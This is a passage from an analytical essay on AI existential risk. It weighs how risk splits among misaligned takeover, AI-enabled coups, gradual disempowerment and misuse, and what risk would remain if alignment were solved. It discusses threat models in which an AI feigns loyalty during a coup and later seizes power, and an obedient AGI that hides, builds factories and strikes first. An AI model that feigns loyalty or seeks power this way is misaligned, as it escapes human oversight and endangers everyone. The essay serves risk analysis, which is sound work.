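The last objection is that AI good enough to run a coup would be misaligned, and so would take power for itself before any human could. Davidson agrees that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be foolish to give it an army. But most people who worry about misalignment expect AI to look loyal when it isn't. In that case, the president would stage his coup and the AI would later replace him. Davidson thinks failed alignment affects who ends up with power more than it affects the chance of a coup.

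A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup attempt gives a misaligned AI its best opportunity to seize power. People who attempt a coup with AI have to trust it with force, and they can't easily ask other humans to supervise it because those humans might object. The commenter added that a successful human coup would be evidence that the AI was not misaligned, since it could have taken over the country itself but handed power to the person who asked.

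Suppose Davidson's 10% includes coups whose leaders are later replaced by misaligned AI, and that this happens in three out of ten coups. A forecaster who classifies each future by who ends up in charge would then move 3 of the 10 percentage points to misaligned takeover. Some of those takeovers would happen only because people trying to seize power had given the AI an army. Preventing coups would therefore also reduce the risk from misalignment, even though the published shares list the two separately.

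## How much risk is assigned to gradual disempowerment?

Few people have estimated the risk of gradual disempowerment, and their estimates rarely describe the same event. One guess is that it is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment, while Critch gives a version of it a 50% probability. Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment can happen without plotters whom others could try to catch, because each step can look sensible to the firm, voter or government that takes it.

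### Why societies have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that all three depend on human work and thought, and so would fail if they neglected people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

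In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People have money because their work is useful, and firms make what people want because people have money. If AI does nearly all the work, wages largely disappear and firms have less reason to serve ordinary customers. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people, but AI might do those too. The decline could begin early, since students and employers who expect a job to disappear will spend less on training for it.

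In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says he expects firms to stop wanting to hire adults even at very low wages, just as they wouldn't want 12-year-olds on the staff at a dollar an hour. Many economists would object that there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring. He answers that hiring people also has costs besides wages.

Culture depends on people too, because ideas need people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep such an ideology alive without human followers. Duvenaud gives a much milder early example of people's attachment to AI. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in 2025, users who had formed close relationships with it protested so strongly that the company kept it running. He concedes that this wasn't disempowerment,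 because the users got what they wanted. But it shows that people may campaign to give AI resources without anyone planning it.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Davidson's argument about coups starts from this fact, but Duvenaud applies it to governments that never stage a coup. He cites an account that Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets, which beat armies of knights and untrained peasants, needed educated soldiers. If competition once forced rulers to invest in their people, it could later force them to stop. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, but they vary widely. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where the ruler can purge anyone who causes trouble, with Norway, where a strong democracy shares the money. Norway's example suggests that good institutions can survive when a state no longer needs its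 citizens' taxes, though Norway's government still needs their work.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another shifts the burden between them. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, so it would gain leverage over them just as it stopped needing them. Giving the state power to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would similarly give officials more say over what citizens hear.

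Duvenaud adds that a fixed public income would turn politics into a contest over shares. People without jobs would have time and good reason to campaign, and AI to help them. Governments might find that much agitation unmanageable and restrict it. In the past, governments had to let people move around and organise because the economy needed them to.

He expects life to be comfortable at first, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger comes after the machine economy has doubled many times and land or energy grows scarce. A family living on an acre of land might then look selfish to a society that could use the same resources to run millions of digital minds.

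### Which steps need misaligned AI

Most of this could happen with AI that does exactly what its users ask, but the last stage is harder to explain that way. If every system serves an owner, the land that one family loses goes to a company that other people own. Most of humanity may lose its influence, but the owners keep theirs, and the result is an oligarchy.

Everyone would be disempowered only if the owners of AI systems lost control too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to supervise, and that some systems may in effect own themselves. Duvenaud, a co-author, doubts that society could deny AIs legal rights forever if they were the most productive and persuasive beings in it. Another co-author expected limits on AI rights to be the first and most important safeguard to fail.

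| Step | Does it need AI with unintended goals? |
|---|---|
| Firms replace workers | No |
| States depend less on citizens | No |
| Redistribution makes citizens dependent on the state | No |
| Harmful ideas spread without human followers | Not necessarily, but the AI systems must act with little human direction |
| Owners lose control of the machine economy | No, if competition makes them delegate everything; yes, if AI uses that power for ends nobody chose |

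Any estimate of existential risk depends heavily on the last row, which has the least support. Duvenaud calls the question of whether owners would keep their property one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and says he has no decisive argument that they would lose it.

### Earlier versions

Worries about gradual disempowerment predate the term. Kulveit and colleagues trace one to Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that evolutionary pressures might slowly erode humanity's core values. Christiano came closer to the current idea in Part 1 of his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", where he warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe". This is the survey scenario in which AIs pursue easily measured goals.

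In Christiano's version of the argument, AI systems pursue the wrong target, whereas in the newer version they help people compete for a wrong target set by the market. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and video makers know it is poor, but the market rewards the makers for views, so giving each of them a perfectly obedient AI would only produce more clickbait.

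Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes "decisive" risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from "accumulative" risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Kulveit and colleagues describe a different ending, in which the economy may be booming when people lose their influence. The causes also differ. Kasirzadeh's smaller harms include cyberattacks and propaganda, so part of an accumulative catastrophe could begin as misuse.

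Chin's category "gradual loss of control" combines Kasirzadeh's definition, which ends in a critical event, with an example that follows Kulveit and colleagues, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive. A probability for that category would cover both a sudden collapse and a slow decline.

### The published numbers

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" but give no probability. The highest number that people connect with their argument is the 70% to 80% that Duvenaud gave in August 2025 for doom by 2100. This is a total for doom from any cause, although Wiblin had asked Duvenaud to divide his estimate between acute and gradual disempowerment. Readers could easily take it as an estimate of gradual disempowerment alone, because Wiblin reports it directly after a summary of that thesis.

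Duvenaud also said that people will most likely lose some influence gradually, and then alignment will fail or someone will stage a faster takeover. If so, much of his 70% to 80% estimate may belong under misaligned takeover or seizure of power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, gives a much lower estimate. It guesses that such scenarios are one-tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those two risks were 10% each, gradual disempowerment would add 1 percentage point and make up about 5% of the three combined.

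*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes nearly the opposite view but gives no number. It treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline outcome if developers align AI with its users and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and it considers humans unlikely to survive for long afterwards. Because this claim is conditional, someone who accepts it but expects a takeover to come first would still assign gradual disempowerment a small share of the risk.

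| Source | Event | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Permanent human disempowerment through incremental AI progress | None stated | "Substantial", no number |
| Duvenaud | Almost everything he values is destroyed, from any cause | 2100 | 70% to 80% |
| Duvenaud, if a thriving world of competing AI counts as good | A lasting world power gets values mostly wrong | 2100 | 5% to 10% |
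| Critch | Extinction through industrial dehumanization | By 2050 for 40 of the 50 points | 50% |
| *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | Gradual disempowerment | None stated | A tenth as likely as power concentration or misalignment catastrophe |
| Commenter quoted earlier | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or loss of democracy | None stated | About 40% |

Critch's 50% is the only absolute probability in the table for a slow process alone, and it covers only extinction. None of the figures is specifically for the event Kulveit and colleagues describe, a permanent loss of human influence, whether or not it kills anyone.

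### No date and no agreed threshold

Gradual disempowerment, unlike a pandemic or a coup, doesn't happen at a particular moment, so estimates of its risk depend heavily on the time horizon. If it added half a percentage point of risk each year, while misaligned takeover added 10 points in the first decade and none after that, gradual disempowerment would make up a third of the combined risk after ten years (5 points of 15) and 79% after 75 years (37.5 of 47.5). Christiano's ten-year horizon would leave out most of the process as Duvenaud imagines it.

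Forecasters would also need to agree on what to measure. Some of Duvenaud's colleagues are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions that forecasters could answer, but he thinks good questions are hard to write. People could mistake early benefits for evidence that AI is safe. For example, a politician who relies on AI advice may serve voters better at first and later become a mouthpiece for the AI. The share of income that goes to humans could also mislead, because hybrids of people and machines might win the legal right to count as human.

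A third assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment is that AI progress continues without interruption, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. A forecaster who expects progress to stall should give a lower estimate of the risk, even if the rest of the argument is right.

### Is it a catastrophe if people are content?

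The largest source of disagreement may be moral. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked forum readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. Its introduction notes that many people who focus on the long-term future would count disempowerment by AI as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly.

The invented figures below show how this affects one person's estimate. In every row, the person has the same beliefs about the future, gives misaligned takeover a 10% chance, and counts each future only once.

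| What counts as gradual disempowerment | Probability | Share of the combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes nearly all important decisions | 40% | 80% |
| People also have no way to take control back | 20% | 67% |
| People are also destitute or dead | 8% | 44% |

Duvenaud's own estimate would change even more, falling from 70–80% to 5% or 10% if he counted a world of flourishing, competing AI beings as a good outcome. The remaining risk is that a stable world power, human or machine, locks in bad values. Gradual disempowerment would then account for almost none of his total, although he would still expect the same events.

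*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI need not be bad. It says people are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might govern better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Duvenaud partly agrees. He thinks that in a good future AI probably makes most decisions, provided that people who looked at the results would approve of them. This makes a handover acceptable in the first row of the table but not in the second, where people who disapproved could do nothing about it.

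Both sides cite the decline of the English aristocracy. One forum commenter pointed out that aristocrats lost power during the Industrial Revolution without necessarily becoming worse off. As Duvenaud understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country grew far richer. Even on his account, the decline was tolerable for most of them, but they lived among other humans who needed the same food, houses and laws, which an economy of machines might not maintain.

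### Wouldn't obedient AI warn people?

Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that, if everyone has an AI that serves their interests, it should notice the danger and tell them how to vote, invest and organise. But he first replies that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. Many Europeans could see the First World War approaching, and employees watch their companies grow more bureaucratic every year. A leader who takes the AI's advice and slows automation may also lose power to one who does not.

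These examples show that a warning may not be enough, but they don't show that warnings usually fail. AI could also improve cooperation. Wiblin suggested that rival countries might build an AI that all of them could inspect and trust to enforce a treaty. Duvenaud agreed that people's ability to coordinate will probably increase while their influence declines, and that the outcome depends on which happens first. He guesses that competition will win, but asks people not to take that guess very seriously.

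His second reply is that governments may not let citizens have fully loyal AI. They have good reason to stop AI from helping people build bombs, and they might extend the ban to helping people organize an effective protest, while officials keep the unrestricted version. This is plausible, but it makes disempowerment less accidental, and a government that deliberately denies its critics this help is close to seizing power.

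*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge, whereas they might not notice a takeover or coup until it is too late to stop. The turkey comparison is the best answer, because it explains how a slow process could still surprise people. It works less well for the early stages, since everyone will notice mass unemployment.

### Owners and voters

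People would begin with legal control of both the machines and the government. If they owned every AI, they would receive all the profits and could be richer than ever. Duvenaud accepts this for the early years but expects ownership to be very unequal. When he spoke, ordinary savers could not directly buy shares in private AI companies such as Anthropic. People who lost their savings would no longer be able to rebuild them by working. Over a longer period, taxes could also take property from its owners, as property taxes today push some older people out of houses larger than they need.

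Wiblin replied that humans would surely negotiate a permanent share of the Earth, which is a negligible part of the resources in space. Greenblatt makes a similar point about survival after an AI takeover. Duvenaud answered that such a bargain needs someone who can make promises on behalf of everybody. A city government can protect a forest full of monkeys, but without a government, each new household at the edge has its own reason to clear a little more.

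Voters could elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge. Duvenaud thinks these politicians would find no workable way to slow automation without falling behind other countries, and voters would be disappointed at each election. Wiblin doubted that international competition would be fierce enough to force democratic leaders to act against their voters. The history of Prussia can't settle this, because it shows that competition once changed how a state treated its people but not how strong the pressure has to be. Duvenaud's argument is more convincing for a small country beside an aggressive rival than for two great powers that could agree to slow down.

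### Does it belong in another category?

Some critics accept much of the argument about gradual disempowerment but deny that it is a separate source of risk. They classify the outcome as an alignment failure if AI ends up with power that people didn't mean to give it, and as a seizure of power if a few owners end up with the power.

The first half of this depends on what alignment means. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for whole societies as well as AI systems, so by their definition gradual disempowerment is a failure of alignment. Duvenaud has written that it is "perhaps a subset or extension of" the alignment problem. But under the narrower definition of technical alignment given at the start, cases in which people lose their influence even though every AI obeyed remain separate from misalignment.

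Gradual disempowerment can be hard to separate from a seizure of power, since Duvenaud himself expects wealth and political power to concentrate. He says his main fear isn't that one party will make itself permanent, because any party in office would face the same pressure to disempower the public. Unlike a seizure of power, gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to want it. Still, if a small group ends up in charge and uses AI to stay there, it seems right to call that a seizure of power, however slowly the group got there.

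Author B, from the first table, assigns 5 of 20 percentage points of risk to gradual disempowerment. The next table shows B's shares under each view. In the last row, B classifies each future by its final step, and assumes that futures ending in a misaligned takeover account for 2 of the 5 points, those ending in a coup for 2, and those ending in neither for 1.

| How B treats gradual disempowerment | Misaligned takeover | Misuse | Seizure of power | Gradual disempowerment |
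|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate source | 25% | 15% | 35% | 25% |
| Form of misalignment | 50% | 15% | 35% | 0% |
| Form of seizure of power | 25% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Classified by the final step | 35% | 15% | 45% | 5% |

B's total stays at 20% throughout. The change would be far greater for Critch, because counting all of industrial dehumanization as misalignment would raise misalignment's share of his total from 41% to 100%.

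## How much risk remains if technical alignment is solved?

Solving technical alignment would change how likely misuse, seizure of power and gradual disempowerment are, and people disagree about what solving it means. Adding up an author's estimates for these three catastrophes is therefore an unreliable way to find the residual risk, meaning the AI risk that would remain if alignment were solved. The sum is 4% for author A in the first table and 15% for author B.

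### What counts as solved

In a September 2024 LessWrong post, *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, Seth Herd distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned AI does what the person in charge of it wants. A value-aligned AI acts on values that humanity broadly shares, so it would refuse to help a terrorist who owned it. Technical alignment normally means intent alignment, which is also the aim of most alignment research on leading systems.

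The line between the two is not sharp. A commenter on Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) pointed out that anyone with an AI that truly follows instructions could tell it to do the right thing, and it would. The difference then depends on who gives the instruction. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* similarly argues that a method that can point an AI at everyone's flourishing can also point it at anything else, so some person or group will have to choose the target.

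Humane values may also be easy to remove from a model. Another of Herd's commenters noted that people can turn a value-aligned model with published weights into a merely obedient one without losing much of its ability. Value alignment therefore protects people only while everyone who controls a powerful system leaves its values in place.

"Solved" could also mean either that a method exists or that everybody uses it. One forum writer imagines a misaligned takeover that happens even though the leading developer knows how to align superintelligence. Alignment takes time, and the company skips it because it fears that a competitor will build superintelligence first, or because its chief executive wants more power. The superintelligence then kills everyone.

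| | A method exists | Every developer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys its operator | All four sources remain, including takeover by systems whose developers skipped the work | Misuse, seizure of power and gradual disempowerment remain |
| AI shares humane values | Takeover remains, and so do misuse and seizure of power with systems that lack those values | Mainly mistakes about which values to build in, and failures of coordination |

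One person could give a residual of 30% for the top left of the table and 5% for the bottom right without any inconsistency.

### Two residuals from Christiano's figures

Christiano estimates a 46% chance of an irreversibly ruined future, and takeover accounts for 22 of those percentage points. Young drew this division as branching futures. If every future that would have ended in takeover turned out well instead, the chance of a ruined future would still be 24%.

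This is optimistic, because a future without a takeover can still end in a war or a permanent dictatorship. The alternative is to spread the 22 points for takeover proportionally over all other outcomes, good and bad. Those outcomes total 78 points, of which 24 are bad, so the remaining risk would be 24/78, or about 31%.

Both results come from adding 24% to 22% times the chance that a future rescued from takeover goes wrong in some other way. If that chance is zero, the remaining risk is 24%. If it is 31%, the same as in Christiano's other futures, the remaining risk is also 31%. If it is higher, say 50%, the remaining risk is 35%. It might well be higher, since a race that leads one company to deploy a system it doesn't understand could also lead two countries to war.

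Both calculations remove all 22 points, but 7 of those are for takeovers by smarter AI that human-built systems create. If people solve alignment for the systems they build but those systems fail to solve it for their successors, only 15 points disappear, and the residual is 31% by subtraction or about 36% in proportion (31/85). Christiano thought takeover was 80% to 90% likely eventually if nobody ever tried to prevent it and nothing else went wrong first, well above his 50% for human-built systems alone. That gap is a reason to take this scenario seriously, since each new generation of AI would be another chance to fail.

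The remaining risk is much lower if the outcome is the death of most humans. Christiano puts the chance of this from causes other than AI takeover at 9%. Subtracting the takeover deaths therefore leaves a 9% risk, while dividing that 9% by his 78% chance of no takeover gives about 12%.

### Why neither is the true conditional

Christiano estimated the risks of war, terrorism and dystopia for a world where alignment might or might not work. If alignment certainly works, more people can use powerful AI for what they want. A president who doubts that military robots will obey him has a good reason not to rely on them in a coup, and solving alignment would remove that reason. Companies and armies would also put AI in charge of more things, and sooner.

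Those 24 points could therefore grow. If other catastrophes became 50% more likely in the futures without a takeover, the 31% would rise to 46%, which is Christiano's original total, and solving alignment would not have reduced the overall risk. If trustworthy AI instead halved the other risks, the remaining risk would be about 15%.

The remaining risk also depends on how the solution comes about. If developers solved alignment, that would suggest that they had taken their time, or that governments had made them, and a world that careful would probably handle other dangers better too. A solution simply handed to companies in the middle of a race would not be evidence of such care. A forecaster asked about risk "given that alignment is solved" may have either case in mind, and should usually give a lower estimate for the first.

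### What people have said directly

Very few people have published an estimate of the risk that would remain if alignment were solved. Critch comes closest, with figures that imply a 77% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization if humanity keeps control of the first AGI systems. But keeping control is a different condition from solving alignment, since Critch thinks regulation is the main thing that could reduce the early risk of losing control, in particular a ban on fully automated AI research that gets out of control. He says that work on AI obedience helps with much of this early risk but doesn't address industrial dehumanization, because some of the people whom AI obeys will be indifferent to human survival. On that view, the 77% should stay about the same whether alignment research or regulation prevents the early disaster.

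Wiblin reports that Duvenaud puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%, a total that includes the risk from misalignment. If misaligned takeover made up half of a 75% total, the risk remaining after alignment was solved would be 37.5% if that half were simply subtracted, or 60% if the probabilities of all other outcomes were scaled up proportionally to sum to 100%. The remaining risk could therefore be very high even if Duvenaud attributed much of the total to misalignment.

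At the other extreme, a commenter in a forum discussion of life after alignment defined solving alignment as being able to make an AGI want whatever any person or group wants. The commenter thought most of the other questions in the discussion would then need no separate solution, but gave no numerical estimate of the remaining risk.

| Author | What "solved" means | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (derived) | No AI takeover | 24% or 31% |
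| Christiano (derived) | No takeover by systems that humans build | 31% or 36% |
| Ngo (derived) | Alignment always comes before AI can take over | 7%, with a further 33% unclassified |
| Reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares (derived) | Misaligned AI does not kill or disempower everyone | About 8% |
| Critch (derived) | Humanity keeps control of the first AGI systems | 77%, extinction only |
| Duvenaud | AI follows its operators' goals | No number; his total is 70% to 80% |
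| Herd | AI takes orders from whoever runs it | "Frighteningly likely", no number |

Ngo's residual is low because he set misuse at 10% of the futures he could classify, whether or not anyone solved alignment. His model therefore doesn't allow for obedient AI making misuse worse. The reviewer's 8% is a single guess about people using AI. Both residuals depend on the part of each estimate that got the least attention.

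### Many obedient AGIs

Herd gives the most detailed account of how AI that follows orders could still go wrong. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because this seems easier to achieve than humane values and makes it possible to correct mistakes along the way. Another reason is that the people in charge like power and somewhat prefer their own values to the average of humanity's.

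He also thinks the first group with an AGI probably would not perform a "pivotal act", a step that stops anyone else from building one. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will have to rely on ordinary methods, such as hacking rival projects and then monitoring everyone for new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and a company's leaders may not dare to try. A government is more likely to try, but the danger of escalation would also be greater.

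Without a pivotal act, more and more people will control AGIs that can improve themselves. Eventually one of them may order an AGI to hide, build its own factories (underground or even off the Earth) and attack once it has a plan that will work. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once by a growing number of players, in which whoever strikes first probably wins.

The risk rises steeply with the number of people or governments that control a superintelligent system. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack in ten years is then about 5% with 5 of them, about 39% with 50, and over 99% with 500. Herd thinks humanity could survive a handful of these systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He notes that the nuclear standoff has held so far with only nine countries.

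A commenter questioned that "only", because every additional nuclear power is another country that might punish an attacker. This deterrent works if the other countries can see who is attacking and hit back. In Herd's scenario, the attacker stays hidden until retaliation is useless. His argument therefore depends on how well such a build-up could be concealed, and he gives little evidence on that.

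Another commenter saw a contradiction. If striking first wins, a pivotal act is feasible, because it is itself a first strike. If a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker can't stop new rivals from appearing either. The reply was that a pivotal act can be feasible but very bloody, so responsible people would put it off, and the person who finally did it might be the worst candidate. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on who is willing to act as well as on what the technology allows.

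The assumption that attack beats defence also drew criticism. One reader accepted it for biotechnology but doubted it for most other fields. Another expected people to give AI increasing autonomy peacefully, so that humans would lose control through economic change before anyone had a reason to fight. The remaining risk could be as high on this view as on Herd's, but it would count as gradual disempowerment instead of seizure of power.

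### The price of keeping the number small

Herd considers several solutions. A few AGI holders with similar values could jointly prevent further projects. A coalition of them could monitor everyone, perhaps using encryption to keep most private information private, although Herd doesn't know if that is possible. After reading the comments, he mainly hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will be frightened into declaring a worldwide moratorium on AGI development. They would use their own AGI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely to give other governments a reason to agree. They would then use the time to solve value alignment and launch an AI that acts on its own authority, before "some sociopath(s)" could take over.

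A commenter on Critch's essay argued that even if governments stopped all large training runs and new data centres, better algorithms and hardware would keep making powerful AI cheaper to build. The commenter expected that within ten years it would be within reach of small private data centres, then home servers, then ordinary computers. Lasting enforcement might therefore require governments to close private data centres, confiscate powerful personal computers, block encrypted traffic and inspect one another's secret military sites. The commenter didn't believe any government would go that far. Another commenter agreed that enforcement for ten years would be difficult but thought that even one year would greatly improve humanity's chances of staying in control. Herd's moratorium would have to last only until value alignment is solved, but nobody knows how long that will take.

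Limiting the number of AGIs may reduce misuse and war but make seizure of power more likely, because a group that can find and stop every AI project on Earth could probably stop its political opponents as well. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the only stable good outcomes he can see involve strong global coordination, and that this scares him because a mistake could lock the world into a bad future. A forecaster who expects such limits to succeed should therefore count the risk they may add as well as the risk they prevent.

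### Does alignment work bring the danger closer?

Nielsen thinks aligning AI can make humanity less safe. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to improve it. Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s, and in 2022 it helped make ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race toward superintelligence. Nielsen expects this to keep happening, because each improvement in alignment makes more powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments.

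He doesn't want unaligned superintelligence, and he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer needs strong arms to reach the Olympics, but one who trains only their arms will eventually get slower. He argues that people have likewise mistaken control over AI for safety from it. He says many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he badly wants to be wrong.

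Nielsen also doubts that alignment would last. Consumer companies want well-behaved systems, but armies and intelligence agencies will adapt the same techniques for their own purposes. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Unless one organisation comes to dominate everyone, Nielsen expects several parties to build superintelligent systems that each count as aligned to somebody but have conflicting aims, which is close to Herd's scenario.

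The argument about speed is harder to assess than the argument about stability, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make chatbots usable, and might have found another way within a year or two. ChatGPT is also only one example. Even if Nielsen is right about speed, his argument is more about when the residual risk arrives than how large it is, although giving governments less time to prepare could increase it. Someone who thinks misaligned takeover is likely could accept everything he says about ChatGPT and still want more alignment research.

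### Help with everything else

Optimists reply that aligned AI would help with every remaining problem. It could design vaccines, find hidden weapons factories and negotiate treaties. One of Herd's commenters pointed out that each government or company in his scenario would have superhuman advice, so if a scramble for power is likely to end in disaster and cooperation is better for everyone, their AIs will tell them. A commenter on Christiano's figures made a similar point about the risk that people drive themselves crazy after powerful AI arrives, suggesting that humanity will by then already have had a huge amount of superhuman labour to use on the problem.

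Nielsen doubts that even this help would let institutions keep up with dangerous technology for long, and he points out that there may be no defence against a simple weapon. He acknowledges that people in 5000 BCE would have expected ruin if asked to imagine individuals with 1,000 times their destructive power, and that law and democracy developed instead. He grants that better government helped a lot, but thinks it would be foolish to count on government improving quickly enough again.

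The reply is strongest where nearly everyone wants the same thing. Almost all users of AI want to stop a pandemic or avoid an accidental war, so defenders would have far more AI labour than attackers. The reply is much weaker against a coup, because the person giving the AI its orders is the one seizing power, and good advice would help them succeed. Rivals may also fail to cooperate despite good advice, as Duvenaud argues about gradual disempowerment. Someone who thinks most of the remaining risk comes from misuse should therefore lower their estimate of that risk more in response to this argument than someone who thinks most of it comes from seizure of power.

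### What a residual of 5% or 30% implies

Someone who estimates a higher residual risk may also think solving alignment would reduce risk by more. A pessimist with a total of 90% and a residual of 30% thinks it would remove 60 percentage points of risk, while an optimist who goes from 7% to 5% thinks it would remove 2.

Subtracting the risk that remains if alignment is solved from the total risk does not give the probability of takeover. For Christiano, the total is 46% and the remaining risk is 31%, a difference of 15 points, but he puts takeover at 22%. The other 7 points are futures in which solving alignment would prevent takeover but something else would then go wrong.

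If "solved" means only that AI systems obey, a remaining risk of 5% implies that the author expects people and institutions to cope with extremely capable AI. If it means that every system has humane values nobody can remove, the same 5% reveals little about the author's confidence in institutions, because the definition already rules out most misuse and most coups. An author who gives 30% for obedient AI thinks that fully solving alignment would still leave three times the 10% risk that Ord assigns to unaligned AI.

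## Has the weight moved away from misalignment since 2023?

The weight on misalignment could have moved in three senses since 2023. People may have changed their estimates of how likely a misaligned takeover is and what share of the total risk it makes up. They may also write and talk about it more or less than they did, or have changed their minds about where the next researcher or the next million dollars would do the most good. The main papers on AI-enabled coups and on gradual disempowerment both came out in 2025, but new publications alone don't show that AI safety researchers now consider misalignment a smaller part of the risk.

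Political attention to AI risk can fall even as the danger grows. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He also thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

Safety researchers' attention clearly spread to other sources of risk in 2025, and there is some evidence that many of them want funding to shift too. The very thin evidence on probabilities doesn't show that misalignment's share has fallen. Some safety researchers had begun to rethink the risk from misalignment before 2023, as 69% of those surveyed in 2020 had already lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario.

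### Where the next million dollars should go

The best evidence on money comes from a survey taken in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk work. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers did not ask them to divide that probability by source.

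They did ask whether people who work on existential risk should, "on the current margin", put more or less into each of several areas, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more put into it. Work on making the future better, beyond ensuring survival, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

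A preference of this kind does not show how someone divides the risk. Suppose someone gives misaligned takeover a 15% chance and a seizure of power 5%. Hundreds of people already work on alignment and very few on coups, so this person might expect 50 more researchers to cut the risk of a coup by a tenth, or half a percentage point, but the risk of misaligned takeover by only a hundredth, or 0.15 points. On these estimates, the 50 researchers would reduce the risk more by working on coups, even though misalignment makes up three quarters of the combined risk.

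Some respondents said they had reasoned in roughly this way. One had focused on the problems that seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably handle it, whereas an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those same agencies.

The negative score for misalignment is also fragile. The average was −0.14 across 59 respondents, so it would have been about zero if eight or nine of them had answered one step higher. Nearly all of the negative score came from respondents who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned toward more resources for misaligned takeover. If the events of the following summer shortened people's timelines, the same group might give a positive score today.

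Attendees also wrote memos for the event, and the organisers reported broad agreement that risks from aligned AI "could be equally important to alignment". This is closer to a claim about the size of the risk, but "could be" is tentative, and a smaller risk can be equally important if it is more neglected.

### Objections to the Summit survey

The first critic in the online comments thought the organisers had invited people partly for ideas they already shared. Prominent members of the group then promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority in widely read memos, which the organisers put on the reading list before polling the attendees. The critic guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

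The same critic found the question confusing. Some attendees may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another. The average of −0.14 could combine both readings, which would make it a poor measure of what attendees wanted.

One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected, which seemed fair for an event about existential risk, and that some of the most popular memos had stressed human takeover. But soon after launch the organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos on the risks from aligned AI did well, while some that the organisers had highlighted did not. The organiser also thought, without full data, that many attendees had answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

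That is a reasonable answer to the charge that the organisers steered the result. It doesn't answer the charge that the attendees were atypical, because votes by the same attendees can't settle that. Another commenter listed five groups that the survey might have missed or diluted, including MIRI and campaigners for a pause on AI. An attendee thought that about half of these groups were decently represented. MIRI's staff would presumably have raised the misalignment score.

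The survey shows that many leading people wanted more work on human takeover in early 2026. Nobody appears to have asked a similar group the same question in 2023, so it is unclear whether they would have said so then.

### Few people have revised a division in public

Measuring a change in a researcher's weights requires two estimates that divide the risk in the same way. None of the researchers whose divisions appear above has published one from around 2023 and another from 2026. Carlsmith publicly raised an estimate, but he did so in 2022, and it covers only misaligned power-seeking.

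The AI Impacts surveys do little to fill the gap, because they don't ask researchers to divide the probability of catastrophe by source.

Christiano has come closest to a revision. His 2023 division assigned takeover 22 of 46 points. His 2026 statements include no new division, and only one is closely comparable to a figure he gave in 2023. Events that summer help explain why they sounded so different.

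### After the agents broke out

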